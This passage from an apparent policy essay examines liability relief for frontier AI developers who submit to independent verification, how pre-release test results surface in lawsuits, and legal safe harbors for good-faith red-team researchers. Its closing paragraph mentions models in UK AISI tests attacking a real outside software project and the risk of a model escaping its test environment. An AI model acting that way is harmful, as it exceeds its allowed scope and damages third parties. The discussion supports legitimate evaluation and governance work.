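| Presumption of reasonable care (SB 813 in April 2025) | The same, with evidence that contradicts the presumption | $40 million, because of the message |
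| Cap of $10 million | The same as with no benefit | $10 million |
| Immunity unless the developer was reckless | The manager knew of a serious risk and disregarded it | $40 million or nothing |
| Immunity unless the harm was intentional (SB 813 in March 2025) | The developer meant to cause the harm | Nothing |

The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It would matter most if the hospital had never found the message and had little other evidence, because the developer might then win without a trial.

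With a cap, the hospital can still win and expose what went wrong, but it has to bear $30 million of the loss. The United States already has a version of this in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of sellers of approved anti-terrorism products to an agreed amount of insurance. A cap also makes the risk easier to insure, but one set far below the possible harm gives the developer little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

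If immunity has an exception for recklessness, the parties will argue about what the manager was thinking. Illinois's SB 3444 used this standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises it as protecting frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met further conditions. The hospital's loss might be too small to count as a critical harm.

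OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune (2026) that the bill required very little of developers in exchange for "near total protection" from liability for extreme events. Weil has worked with lawmakers on bills that would increase developers' liability. Other experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill that would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed SB 315, but not SB 3444, among the laws Illinois had enacted. SB 315 requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

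### Whether relief would buy better testing

Supporters of liability relief reasonably argue that a voluntary scheme needs to offer developers something, and that protection from a huge lawsuit could be worth far more to them than good press. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed the original SB 813 also argued that independent experts can update their standards faster than an agency can. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for making the rules predictable without heavy regulation, but warned lawmakers to be careful about who did the certifying.

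The most serious objection is that liability relief may remove the developer's reason to act on what testers find. In the earlier invented example, a developer refused a test because it cost $82 million and brought in only $50 million. Immunity worth $40 million would more than cover the $32 million gap, so the developer might agree. But if the test found a flaw that would cost $15 million to fix and would otherwise cause $60 million of harm to other people, a developer with immunity would save $15 million by leaving it, whereas one that expected to pay for the harm would fix it. Immunity also makes the test less valuable to the developer, since part of the $50 million presumably came from avoiding lawsuits.

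The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar point about businesses that use certified models. If these businesses can be held liable only for intentional harm, they are better off not looking for dangers, because what they learn could count against them. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, stood to benefit from the bill because at the time it hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

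*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen et al., Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour. The law is evidence that audits can be ineffective, but not that liability relief makes them so. Still, a narrow audit combined with broad immunity would be worse than no audit, because injured people would lose their right to compensation and gain almost nothing in return.

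Fathom replies that competition can improve verification if IVOs are held accountable for real-world outcomes and the government can revoke their licences. It also says it accepts no corporate donations. King adds, correctly, that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, but a developer may be happy with one that is quick, competent and lenient, as bond sellers were with rating agencies before 2008. The threat of losing a licence is a better safeguard, provided the regulator discovers bad work before a disaster.

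A narrower form of relief would avoid much of the problem. A law could protect a developer only for the risks an IVO had examined, and only if the IVO had enough time and access before release and the developer had fixed the serious faults the IVO found. In the hospital's case, the developer would lose its protection because it had ignored a known jailbreak. Fewer developers would seek this relief than immunity, but those that did would have to allow adequate testing and fix serious faults. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a more sceptical position and recommends that developers remain liable for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor".

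Protecting the verifiers themselves is easier to justify. A nonprofit with a budget of a few million dollars could not risk being sued for billions because it missed a flaw. The FRONTIER Act would therefore make licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This is probably too generous, since an extremely careless verifier would owe its victims nothing. Requiring IVOs to carry insurance, with liability capped at the insured amount, would give them more reason to be careful.

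### How test results become evidence

Developers may want liability relief partly because a test can strengthen a lawsuit against them. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process known as discovery. A hospital suing a developer could ask for test results, drafts, emails and notes from meetings with evaluators. It could also subpoena the evaluators, although a judge can limit who sees trade secrets.

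The documents matter most as proof of what the developer knew. That knowledge can help establish negligence and can also expose the company to punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation as punishment. The classic example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for one victim, down from the jury's figure of $125 million, partly because Ford had sold the car even though its own crash tests had revealed the danger.

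Developers could try to keep test results secret by having their lawyers hire the evaluator. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and sometimes covers experts who help the lawyer give it. A related rule protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither is well suited to tests before release. Privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer, not the underlying facts, so an engineer who knows about a jailbreak can't refuse to testify about it just because the company also told its lawyers.

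Routine tests are especially hard to protect from disclosure in lawsuits. Capital One hired a consultant through its lawyers to report on its data breach, but a court still ordered the bank to hand over the report. The bank already had a contract with the same firm for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A frontier developer that tests every model before release would have the same difficulty.

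Secrecy would also defeat much of the purpose of bringing in outsiders. If a developer publishes an evaluator's findings in a system card, it usually can't claim they are privileged. If it relies on a test's favourable results in court, it will probably have to reveal the unfavourable ones too. So a developer has to choose between a test its lawyers may be able to keep secret and one that can reassure customers or a jury.

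The FRONTIER Act would only slightly protect developers from disclosure of the reports that IVOs submit to the government. Journalists and competitors could not get these reports through freedom of information requests, but someone suing the developer could still request them in discovery. The bill would even require developers to keep unredacted copies for at least five years.

Congress could go further, as it did for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets hospitals report errors to specialised safety organisations without those reports becoming evidence in most lawsuits, while patients' ordinary medical records remain available. A similar rule for AI could protect an evaluator's candid analysis but not the raw test results. It might encourage franker discussion, but victims would find it harder to prove that a developer had understood a warning.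 They would still seem to lose less than under immunity, because they could sue and use the test results as evidence.

### Whether refusing a test is safer

A developer that never tests its model has no bad results to hand over, but it may still be liable for dangers it should have known about. In a 1973 asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must test their products and keep up with what experts know about the dangers. Courts have not settled how far such rules apply to AI models. The Judiciary Committee, however, listed negligent testing, design and deployment as grounds on which companies can already be liable in California.

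A developer also can't count on avoiding liability just because its competitors skip the same test. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

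Hand later suggested that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The $82 million test in the invented example would have spared other people an expected $200 million of harm, so refusing it would be negligent by this standard. A jury would not have such precise figures, but it could compare a few weeks' delay with the danger described in the developer's own safety policy.

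The injured party would still have to show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is hard when nobody ran it. A developer could argue that outsiders would have missed the flaw in the four days they usually get, or that the flaw appeared only in the final version. It can't make either argument if an evaluator found the flaw and told the company.

Suppose a criminal is ready to exploit a flaw in a model, in an attack that would cost a hospital $40 million. An outside test has a 40% chance of finding the flaw, and fixing it prevents the attack. If the developer refuses the test, the hospital has a 20% chance of winning its case against the developer. If evaluators test the model and miss the flaw, that chance falls to 10%, because the developer can show that it tried. If they find the flaw and the developer does nothing, the chance rises to 80%.

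| Developer's choice | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Refuse the test | $8 million |
| Test and fix what evaluators find | $2.4 million |
| Test and ignore what evaluators find | $15.2 million |

With these invented figures, refusing outside testing is legally safer only for a developer that would ignore the results. This could change if courts rarely punished companies for failing to test, or if evaluators reported so many minor problems that no developer could fix them all. A developer can reduce the risk from unfixed problems by recording why it postponed each fix. A jury might accept a written explanation that the flaw was trivial, but probably not a message saying the fix could wait until after launch.

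### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Independent researchers who test public models have a different legal problem, because the developer has not invited them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) argued that companies' terms of service were deterring legitimate research. Leading companies prohibited most of the tests that could reveal sensitive flaws. Some had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

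Researchers have proposed two protections for outside evaluators. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue evaluators who tested in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as evaluators, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualified. Alternatively, they could suspend accounts but give the account holders a transparent way to appeal.

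Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who avoided the most dangerous topics or shared their findings only with friends because they feared the consequences. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common this is. Such caution is plausible, though, because losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects.

Two American laws add to evaluators' legal worries. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law, making it less likely that breaking a website's terms is in itself a crime. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban has a weaker defence. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, which may include software. It has an exemption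 for security research, but in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar one for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The office reasoned that platforms' control over researchers' accounts was the main obstacle, rather than the copyright law.

Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy helps researchers who look for flaws that would let someone steal data. It is less clear whether it covers those who test whether a model gives racist advice or helps with weapons, and it does not stop a company from suing them.

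In 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their software, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a framework that addresses some of these gaps. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also waives terms of service that conflict with the research and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim against them. Authorisation matters because liability under the computer-misuse law depends on it. But the framework binds only companies that adopt it, and only for systems they control.

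None of these protections gives anyone the right to see an unreleased model. Longpre and colleagues say their proposal concerns models that are already public. A developer could adopt HackerOne's framework in full and still refuse access to every evaluator before launch.

Legal protections for evaluators could indirectly encourage testing before release. If hundreds of researchers can look for flaws without legal risk on the day a model comes out, the developer has less chance of keeping those flaws hidden and more to gain from having a few trusted evaluators find them first.

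Invited evaluators already have the developer's permission, so a safe harbor adds less for them. It is most useful for work the contract does not cover, such as following a worrying result slightly beyond the agreed scope or testing the public version after special access ends. A good clause would protect this work if the evaluator acted in good faith and reported what it had done. It should also stop the developer from closing the evaluator's ordinary accounts after an unflattering report, though it could not force the developer to invite the evaluator back.

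A developer can't promise an evaluator that other people won't sue. When models in UK AISI's tests attacked a real software project, the project's maintainers had no agreement with the institute or with Anthropic. The contract for such a test should settle who pays if a model escapes the test environment and harms someone outside the agreement. The developer could agree to cover those costs if the evaluator followed the agreed security rules. Without that promise, a small evaluator might have to avoid the tests of hacking and autonomy that developers most need outsiders to run.
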